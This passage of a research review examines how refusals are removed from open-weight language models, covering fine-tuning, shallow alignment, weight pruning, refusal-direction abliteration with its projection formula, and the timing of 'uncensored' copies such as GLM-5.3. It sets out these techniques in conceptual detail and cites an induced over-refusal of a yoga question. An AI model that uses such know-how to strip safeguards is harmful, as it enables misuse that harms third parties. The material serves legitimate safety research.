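The Gemma and Qwen models in *RefusalGuard* are small and date from 2024, so results on them are weak evidence about the best open-weight models of late 2026. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared newer releases, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, with their predecessors and found that refusals had not become uniformly harder to remove. However, it edited the weights directly rather than retraining the models.

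The clearer change is in how much a model can do once it stops refusing. FAR AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that dangerous capabilities increase with model size among Llama 3 models without their safeguards. Retraining on the same ten examples can therefore enable more harm when the model is more capable.

### Two routes to a model without refusals

All of these experiments started with a chat model and trained the refusals out of it. A developer can get a similar product by training a published base model on conversations that contain no refusals. People often call both kinds of model "uncensored" or say their safety training was removed, but the base model had no safety training to remove.

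Retraining a chat model takes less work than starting from the base model. It keeps the developer's expensive conversational training and changes only the refusals, whereas someone starting from the base model has to teach it to hold a conversation, which usually takes far more than ten or a hundred examples. Yang and colleagues chose chat models for their experiments partly because base models are poor at following instructions.

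Gade and colleagues compared their model with WizardLM-Uncensored, a published variant of Llama 2 13B trained to lack guardrails. In one test set, WizardLM-Uncensored refused 13.3% of requests, their model refused 2.1%, and Meta's refused 99.0%. WizardLM-Uncensored was also less helpful than their model with harmful requests overall. The paper does not specify whether WizardLM-Uncensored's developers began with the base model or the chat model, so the comparison is at most a hint about which starting point works better.

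A model with no safety training still doesn't fulfil every harmful request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two base models on the same 330 requests used in the 2023 fine-tuning experiments. Llama 2 7B fulfilled 68.6% of them and Gemma 7B 85.4%.

The second route limits what better safety training can achieve. If a developer publishes the base model alongside the chat model, as Meta did with Llama 2, people can still use the base model even if the chat model's refusals are made permanent. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, give this as one reason why their research on disabling Llama 2's refusals added no risk.

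### Safety training and the first words of an answer

Qi and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour close to that of the base model. They call this shallow safety alignment, and use it to explain why a handful of examples is enough to bring out what a model already knows.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started each of the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had learned from web text that someone who has just apologized and declined seldom goes on to help. Safety training can therefore succeed in tests by making a few opening words more likely.

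To check whether it really works this way, the researchers compared chat models with their base models one token at a time. They needed harmful answers to all 330 requests, and got them from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its refusals. At each position *k* in an answer, they gave both models the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens, and looked at the probabilities the two models assigned to every possible next token *w*. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

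D(*k*) = Σ p_chat(*w*) × log [p_chat(*w*) / p_base(*w*)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero if the models make identical predictions, and grows as the chat model assigns more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later, when the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model without safety training.

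Llama-2-7B-Chat showed the same weakness in its behaviour. It produced a harmful completion in 42.1% of cases when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40.

An example with invented probabilities shows how this makes refusals easy to remove. Suppose a chat model responds to a harmful request with a refusing first word 98% of the time. Suppose also that an answer with a refusing first word never becomes harmful, and that an answer with any other first word becomes harmful with probability 0.60. The overall chance of a harmful answer is then:

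0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, or about 1%

Now a small fine-tuning run lowers the probability of a refusing first word from 0.98 to 0.05 and changes nothing else:

0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, or 57%

The model has gained no new knowledge. The 0.60 was the same before the update, but the model nearly always started with a refusing word, which kept it from reaching that point.

Fine-tuning also tends to change the first word most. It minimizes a sum with one term, −ln p, for each token of the desired answer, where p is the probability the model gives that token. In the example, a harmful answer in the training data begins with a word outside the refusing group. If we treat all such words as one, the first term is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If the model gives each later token a probability of 0.5, each later term is only about 0.7. The first word contributes the largest error, so it produces the strongest push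 on the weights.

When Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the error and the resulting gradients were largest at the first few tokens of the response, where the model's predictions also changed most. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The same mechanism may explain some accidental losses of safety training. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many training datasets go straight to the answer. Fine-tuning on this harmless data therefore has to change the opening words a lot, which may also disturb the openings the model uses to refuse requests. In one experiment on summarizing text, the pressure to change the opening words was strongest at the start of fine-tuning. The harmfulness rate reached 22.1% after ten updates and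 only 25.5% after more than 600.

Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. When the model later trains on ratings of its own answers, it already refuses from the first word, so it rarely begins a harmful answer that could be marked down.

### What happened when the researchers deepened it

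Qi and colleagues tried to fill this gap with artificial examples. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the response began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched to the refusal. They also trained the model on ordinary instructions with its own original answers, which kept the rest of its behaviour stable. As intended, the model then diverged from the base model much more at later positions than before.

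The table shows the harmfulness rates of the original and deepened models, first when the researchers supplied the start of an answer and then after several kinds of fine-tuning.

| Test | Original chat model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on obedience-inducing examples | 79.5% | 53.9% |
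| Fine-tuning to obey only when a secret phrase is present (tested with the phrase) | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

Deeper training nearly solved the problem of supplied openings and greatly reduced accidental loss of safety training, but it helped much less against deliberate removal. In the invented example, it would lower the 0.60 to, say, 0.03, and changing only the first word would then raise the chance of a harmful answer to about 3%. Real harmful training data contains whole answers, however, so fine-tuning can raise the later probabilities too. The researchers had no access to Meta's training process and added their examples to a finished model. Including those examples from the start might work better.

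A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the first words matter. Here the researchers changed the fine-tuning procedure itself, so that it resisted large changes to the first five tokens. For each token in the training data, they multiplied the usual push on the weights by:

2 / (1 + r^β)

Here *r* is the token's present probability divided by its probability in the original chat model, and β sets the strength of the protection. At the start *r* is 1, so the factor is 1 and training proceeds normally. The second to fifth tokens use β = 2, so if one of them becomes ten times as likely as it was in the original model, the factor falls to about 0.02 and training on that token almost stops. Later tokens use β = 0.1, and the same increase lowers the factor only to 0.89.

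When the first five tokens were protected, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples produced a harmfulness rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the normal procedure. With the weak setting at every position, the rate was 86.2%, so nearly all of the reduction came from protecting those opening tokens. The strong setting at every position also kept the model safe, but it prevented useful learning. Accuracy on a maths task was 2.1% after training, compared with 41.7% normally.

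This could help a hosted fine-tuning service, but it does not protect downloaded weights, because whoever retrains them can use the normal procedure.

Later work confirms that the depth of safety training depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged order of training with a standard method on three models. The staged version suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly over roughly the first 128 tokens, and the improvement persisted well beyond the opening. The paper links this to better resistance to supplied openings. That resistance may not extend to retraining, since Qi and colleagues' deepened model withstood supplied openings far better than it withstood harmful training data.

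### Safety-critical weights

To look for the cause, Wei and colleagues estimated how much each weight in Llama 2's 7B and 13B chat models contributed to refusals and how much to ordinary answers. They then set to zero the weights that were important for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

The 7B model originally refused every harmful request, but it refused fewer than 10% after the researchers removed less than 3% of its weights. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Accuracy fell to about 35% when the researchers instead removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, including those that also served ordinary answers. Refusals thus depend partly on the model's general language abilities, such as understanding the request, and partly on a small set of weights that the model can largely do without.

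Three percent of a model with 7 billion parameters is still about 200 million numbers. The finding also does not establish that fine-tuning works by changing those weights. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing weights during fine-tuning, starting with the ones most important for refusals. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse after training on ordinary Alpaca instructions.

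| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped only when there was very little training data. With 50 examples, the model lost most of its refusals even though two thirds of its weights were frozen. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. If so, a developer can't protect refusals by locking the weights that produce them, even on a service where users can't unlock them.

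These rates are much higher than the 16.1% that Llama reached after training on Alpaca in the 2023 experiments. The difference may be partly due to scoring, because Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack. Their table is useful for comparing the rows, but it probably overstates how often the model gave real help.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), a study of fine-tuning, disputes that safety occupies a distinct part of a model, arguing that it has no separate linear subspace. Wei and colleagues tested only Llama 2 and warn that models with different safety training might behave differently.

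### Gaps in the explanation

Changes to the first few words of an answer can't fully explain the effect of fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a fully harmful answer 57.0% of the time when testers supplied the first 40 tokens of its answer, but 87.9% of the time after six updates on harmful examples. The base model reached only 68.6%, so fine-tuning must do more than uncover the behavior that an opening refusal blocks. It may remove some safety training that acts later in the answer, and may also teach the model to answer this kind of request more fully. The test conditions differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

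Evidence also suggests that chat models still represent harm internally long after the opening of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of answers and examined the model's internal activations there. The longer the answers got, the easier it was to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. Activations at the ordinary words of the answer gave a much weaker signal. Safety training, or the original training on web text, had evidently produced an internal signal of harm that persists deep into an answer, but the connection between that signal and refusal seems shallow. *Fool's Gold* cites related work that found separate internal representations of harmfulness and refusal.

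When a model reasons before it answers, its first words are part of the reasoning. Qi and colleagues' measurements on Llama 2 and Gemma 7B don't show where safety training would be concentrated in such a model. *Fool's Gold* notes that tests of tampering rarely state whether the reasoning mode was on, although the mode measurably affects the results.

A change in the opening words of the model's replies also doesn't explain why the effect of retraining spreads so widely. It could explain why training on fraud unlocks malware, if both refusals begin with "I cannot", but not why training only in English removes refusals in other languages. After Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 13B on English examples alone, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 19.5% to 98.5% in Chinese and from 19.0% to 92.5% in French, where refusals start with entirely different words. The English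 examples must have changed something inside the model that refusals in all three languages depend on.

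## Removing refusal by editing the weights

This shared component may be a single direction in the model's internal activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. They then built the removal into the weights, which took no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

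### Finding and removing the direction

As a language model processes text, it keeps a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Each layer of the network reads the list and adds to its numbers, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, an activation marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

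Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just before the answer began. They averaged each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result, *r*, points from a typical harmless request towards a typical harmful one. If r̂ is *r* scaled to length one, this formula removes the direction from any activation *x*:

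x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

The product r̂·x measures how far *x* extends along the direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (2, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is *r* = (0, 4), so r̂ = (0, 1). For a new activation *x* = (3, 6), the product r̂·x is 3 × 0 + 6 × 1 = 6, and subtracting 6 × (0, 1) leaves (3, 0). The first number, which might represent the topic of the request, doesn't change. The second becomes zero for every request, so later layers can't use it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding *r* instead turns the average harmless activation, (2, 1), into the average harmful one, (2, 5).

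In this example the removal goes slightly too far, because it also changes the second number from 1 to 0 for harmless requests. Young notes that the direction in real models also contains part of the average harmless activation. Much of the later work on this technique has been aimed at limiting such side effects.

The averages differ from layer to layer, so the procedure produces many candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues tested each one on requests not used to compute the averages. They kept the one that best suppressed refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else.

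A program can repeat the subtraction every time the model runs. The researchers also showed that applying the same arithmetic once to the weights has an identical effect, because the edited layers can no longer produce output along that direction. This weight edit, the original form of abliteration, produces a complete model that anyone can copy and run like the unedited one.

### Results on 13 chat models

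The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The originals refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. A second test, on 159 other requests, gives exact harmfulness rates for two of the families. The researchers ran it with and without each model's default system prompt.

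| Model | Original, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The edited Llama 2 models still refused most requests when given Llama 2's system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. This offers little protection in practice, since anyone with the weights can leave the prompt out, but it shows that the edited models could still refuse when instructed to. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the prompt's wording doesn't fully explain the difference between the model families, and that Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system prompts in general.

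In the opposite test, the researchers added the direction while giving the models 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse these too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

These interventions are stronger evidence than the difference between the averages. If the harmful requests were shorter than the harmless ones, for example, the averages would also differ along a direction that represents length, even if length had nothing to do with refusing. Removing that direction would, in that case, leave the refusals in place. If refusals disappear when researchers remove a direction, the model must depend on something along it to refuse. If adding the direction makes the model refuse a harmless question about yoga, the direction can cause refusals. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*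 (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) describes removal as evidence that a direction is necessary for a behaviour and addition as a test of whether it is sufficient.

Neither test establishes what concept the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it the "refusal direction" for what it does, and they caution that the concept could be harm, danger or something with no simple name.

Later experiments have reproduced the basic effect, though not always at full strength. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing one direction lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while the rate on harmless requests stayed at 0%. The effect also extends beyond transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used a single rotation to map the refusal direction from a transformer to Falcon-Mamba,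 a non-transformer model, and the direction still controlled refusals there.

### The cost to general ability

Arditi and colleagues compared each edited model with its original on standard tests. In the largest model of each family, scores for general knowledge, science questions and maths showed no consistent loss, with changes ranging from −1.4 to +1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Yang and colleagues had seen the same drop after fine-tuning. A likely reason is that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a good answer can be close to a refusal.

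Editing a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing, and Volkov retrained a model of the same size for even less. The main advantage of editing is that it needs only requests, while fine-tuning also needs examples of harmful answers, which someone has to write or find. Arditi and colleagues argued that their method therefore made removing refusals slightly easier but didn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning.

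### One direction, several or a cone

Other researchers have since disputed the "single direction" in the paper's title. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ordinary answers stayed the same. The directions they found worked about as well as the averaged ones, and the drop in TruthfulQA scores was about 40% smaller on average.

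They then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal, and found cones. A cone contains every mixture of a few arrows at right angles to each other, with no negative amounts. If one arrow points up and another points right, the cone is the quarter of the page between them. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. In the higher-dimensional cones, more of the directions they sampled controlled refusal poorly, especially in smaller models.

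Removing any one of several directions can stop a model from refusing, partly because directions at right angles can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, that removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. Several directions met this condition and still controlled refusals, although each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together led to more harmful answers than removing the averaged direction did.

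This is good evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism, but it has one weakness. The researchers optimized all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the averaged direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, such as hate speech, help with crimes, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as a human. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to 0.

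Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The refusals differed in style. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced moral judgements or legal disclaimers.

Removal gave a less uniform result. The table shows the share of refused requests that each model stopped refusing.

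| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Best direction from one category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Direction averaged over all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The last row partly supports the single-direction account, which Joad and colleagues conclude is incomplete. The mixed direction is also a single direction, and removing it eliminated most refusals of every kind. Their explanation is that all the categories share a core of internal features, while a larger number of specialized features shape the wording. Removal seems to depend on calculating the direction from harmful requests that are varied enough.

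Wang and colleagues tested how many directions are needed by removing or adding one, two, three or five at a time in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and using more helped little, though three different ways of calculating the direction all worked. They also told the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Even five directions could not reliably control these refusals, which may be relevant to the edited Llama 2 models that still refused under their system prompt.

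These results are mostly compatible. Several directions can control refusal, so the one Arditi and colleagues found is not unique, but one well-chosen direction is usually enough to suppress most refusals of harmful requests. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can therefore usually ignore the other directions, but a developer who protects only one may leave others exposed. All of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

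### Recognizing harm and refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's recognition of harmful requests is largely separate from its refusal of them. A model edited to remove the refusal direction may therefore still recognize that a request is harmful.

They examined the model's activations at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last token before the answer. The useful cases were those in which the model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When it accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but just before the answer they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. The earlier activations therefore reflected how harmful the request was, and the later ones whether the model would refuse it.

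The researchers calculated a direction at each point. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' slides. Adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so an ordinary conversation can't show whether they do different things. So the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and allowed it to answer only "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

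A reader of Zhao and colleagues' forum post about the paper objected that "No" is a proper answer to this question, not a refusal, so the test may show only that the refusal direction makes negative words more likely. The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly, by directly triggering the words a model uses to refuse. That would fit Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the start of an answer.

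Later studies generally support the separation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a similarity of 0.16 in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Its results also varied by model family. Refusals appeared to depend specifically on harm in two of four models and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers, in a form largely shared across languages. The change that produces a refusal comes later and is nearly at right angles to this signal. A model can therefore detect harm in several languages but refuse less reliably in some of them.

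Refusal can also weaken without an edit to the weights, even when the model's ability to detect harm stays intact. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass each text through the same layers several times. With only two passes, one model's refusal score fell to 78% of its normal value, while its harm detection did not change. With one pass, its refusal score fell to 16% and its harm detection only to 96%, but the model also lost much of its ability to do ordinary tasks.

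The separation between harmfulness and refusal may explain why fine-tuning on one kind of harm unlocks others. In their forum post, Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. Training on fraud could therefore weaken a signal that the model also uses to refuse malware requests. They offer this as a possible cause and leave it to future work. It is consistent with another of their results, reported in the abstract of the published paper, that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had minimal impact on its internal judgement of harm.

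Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads that judgement from the model's activations. On Qwen2, it identified 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The provider of a hosted model could use such a detector to catch requests that a fine-tuned version no longer refuses, but like other outer safeguards, it would not constrain people who run downloaded weights.

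### Editing becomes routine

Arditi and colleagues wrote their own code and chose each direction through a series of tests. Open-source tools were available by December 2025, when *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) compared four of them on 16 models. One worked on all 16. Newer tools search for a good edit automatically. They try many versions, count the remaining refusals, measure how much the model's ordinary behaviour has changed, and keep the version that best balances the two.

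In Young's experiments in November 2026, a search of this kind on models with 22 to 32 billion parameters took a median of 18 minutes on one GPU with a direction-based method and 81 minutes with an optimization-based method. Young found that other people had already published modified copies of nine of the ten original models used.

### Young's comparison of older and newer models

The developer of the optimization-based method had claimed that editing with a refusal direction is easy on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. If so, newer safety training might be harder to remove. Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family, 9 to 23 months apart.

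He edited every model with at least three direction-based methods, including the original averaging method, a variant designed to limit side effects and one that removes several directions. The optimization-based method adjusts the weights without looking for a direction. It makes the model process harmful requests much as it processes harmless ones, while keeping its treatment of harmless requests the same. Each search tried 100 edits and selected the one that produced the fewest refusals among those that changed the model's ordinary behaviour only slightly.

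Young then gave the original and edited models 972 harmful prompts that he had not used to choose the edits. Of these, 772 came from four public test sets and 200 from his own collection of requests for malicious code. The table shows the refusal rates for the older and newer model in each pair, as scored by an automatic judge called WildGuard, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Older and newer model | Originals | Direction-based edits, average | Optimization-based edit |
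|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 77%, 90% (+13.1) | 31%, 42% (+10.7) | 6%, 40% (+34.4) |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 88%, 89% (+1.0) | 61%, 66% (+4.7) | 27%, 0.6% (−26.0) |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 83%, 84% (+0.8) | 21%, 58% (+36.9) | 13%, 11% (−2.5) |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | 56%, 74% (+17.9) | 14%, 13% (−1.2) | 5%, 4% (−0.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72%, 88% (+16.4) | 25%, 42% (+17.3) | 5%, 19% (+14.2) |

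The change in remaining refusal ranged from −1 to +37 points with the direction-based methods and from −26 to +34 with the optimization-based method, so removal did not become uniformly harder. The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. Before editing, the two models refused about equally often, but direction-based edits left far more refusals in the newer one, Olmo 3.1. The optimization-based edit removed most of that model's refusals.

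The optimization-based edit reduced Gemma 4's refusal rate to 0.6%, while the original averaging method left it at 90.1%, slightly above that of the unedited model. Someone who tried only the averaging method would have wrongly concluded that Gemma 4's safety training withstands editing.

Some of the increases may have little to do with resistance. The newer Mistral model and both newer Qwen models refused more than their predecessors before any edit, so they had more refusals to lose. After Young subtracted this initial difference, the direction-based increase was close to zero for both Qwen pairs, and Mistral's small decrease became a large one. Gemma's direction-based increase came entirely from the malicious-code prompts, where the rate rose by 49.3 points, while it fell by 6.8 points on the public test sets.

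Even when a newer model does resist this editing, better safety training is only one possible cause. The paired models also differ in size, architecture and training data, and some network designs allow part of a removed direction to return.

Most of the edits reduced general ability little, if at all. Average scores on five tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points across the 42 edited models in the main comparison. But fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. Among the answers from the four pairs of larger models that WildGuard had not counted as refusals, a second classifier judged about 75% harmful.

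The biggest limitation is that Young ran each search only once on the larger models. This matters most for the optimization-based results, because each figure comes from a single edited model rather than an average over several methods. When he repeated the searches on the small Qwen pair, the remaining refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14.2-point increase after the optimization-based edit disappeared. Of the changes in the table after editing, only the direction-based increase for OLMo was clearly larger than this variation under both statistical assumptions Young considered.

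The scores also come from automatic judges, and nobody checked a sample of the answers by hand. One judge, WildGuard, comes from the same developer as OLMo, and OLMo's training data included prompts from WildGuard's training dataset, which could bias WildGuard's scores for OLMo. A judge from another developer still found an increase of 32.3 points, so the main OLMo finding doesn't depend on WildGuard alone. Young also switched off step-by-step reasoning, which can contribute to refusals in models that use it.

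Editing can remove more refusals than Young's figures show. A modified copy of Qwen3.8-27B published by someone else refused 1.4% of the same prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version. Another person's copy of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Both copies differed more from the original model's ordinary behaviour than Young's versions did, but their average test scores were within one point of the original's. Developers who train models to withstand direction-based edits would therefore need to test them against other methods and longer searches as well.

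## Release dates and the appearance of modified copies

Published copies like the two Young tested also give some idea of how soon after a model's release people remove its refusals. Users post these copies on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open-weight models. The table covers four releases between July 2023 and August 2026 and gives the earliest removal of refusals with a usable date for each, though earlier removals may have taken place. GLM-5.3 has two rows because the evidence for its earliest date is weak.

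| Model | Weights published | Earliest dated removal | Method | Quality of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | October 2023 | Fine-tuning by two research teams | Firm for the papers; earlier removals are likely |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | June 13, 2024 | Weight editing, in a public guide | Firm for the guide; earlier removals are likely |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Before the release | Fine-tuning by OpenAI itself | Developer's own account; no firm date for the first outside copy |
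| GLM-5.3 | August 28, 2026 | August 29, 2026 | Weight editing by an uploader | Rests only on the uploader's page |
| GLM-5.3 | August 28, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | Weight editing by a startup | News report from the same week |

### Llama 2, Llama 3 and gpt-oss

Meta published the Llama 2 weights in July 2023, and papers by Qi and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues followed in October. Both teams tested the chat model before and after retraining it, so there is little doubt that retraining removed its safety training. The gap of almost three months is a poor guide to how hard the removal was, since Yang and colleagues needed no more than an hour of training per model.

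Gade and colleagues tested an "uncensored" variant of Llama 2 13B that autumn, but it doesn't provide an earlier date because its developers may have started from the base model. The same doubt applies to any early Llama 2 variant whose uploader did not record which model they started from.

The earliest firm date for Llama 3 is June 13, 2024, about two months after Meta released it, when Labonne (2024) explained how to remove a model's refusals by editing its weights in the how-to article *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*. His opening example was Llama 3's chat models, which he called "heavily censored", though he also described their refusals as crucial for preventing misuse. He drew on a blog post by Arditi and colleagues, so the method was already public, and somebody may well have used it on Llama 3 earlier. Volkov's retraining experiments, published in July, are better evidence that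 removal worked, because he measured how often the models fulfilled harmful requests before and after retraining.

The first documented removal of gpt-oss's safety training came before the model's release. OpenAI retrained the model for misuse as part of its own risk testing, then published the original weights in August 2025. It did not publish the retrained version, but it knew at release that further training could remove the refusals.

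Much of the apparent drop in delay in the table, from three months to one day, comes from comparing research papers with uploaded files. A paper takes months to write, but an uploader can post a modified model as soon as it is ready. Someone may also have posted a modified Llama 2 within days. The GLM-5.3 dates are more informative because they show how little time people needed to modify a very large, recent model.

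### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

The Chinese developer Z.ai, called Zhipu AI in China, announced GLM-5.3 on Friday, August 14, 2026. Customers could use the model through Z.ai's subscriptions and programming interface (API), but the company withheld the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would spend two weeks testing and strengthening its controls before publishing the weights.

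Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. The model's ability to turn them into working attacks grew more than the company had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require of organizations before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

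*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai described three layers of protection for GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also initially limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

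Of these measures, only the training to reject malicious tasks carries over to the downloaded weights. Axios reports that the company acknowledged in its announcement that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The two-week delay may still have helped in a way that doesn't depend on refusals. Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Each flaw that partners fixed during the delay left one fewer for attackers to find with the downloaded model, but two weeks is a short time for this work.

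A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights. The researcher took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. Concordia AI has an interest in the matter because it wrote its risk management framework for open-weight models with Z.ai.

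Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German website for IT professionals. A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had come out the day before. KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't judge what Z.ai achieved with the delay.

The licence for the large model lets people change, fine-tune, share and sell it. Its one unusual safety condition is that a company that offers AI models as a service and has more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a safety review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. This covers the biggest cloud companies, but a small firm can remove the model's refusals and sell the result without asking permission.

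### The first modified copies of GLM-5.3

One uploader's page for a modified GLM-5.3 is dated August 29, the day after the release. This date is not independently confirmed. The uploader typed it next to the word "Updated", so it may refer to a change in the description rather than to when the files became available.

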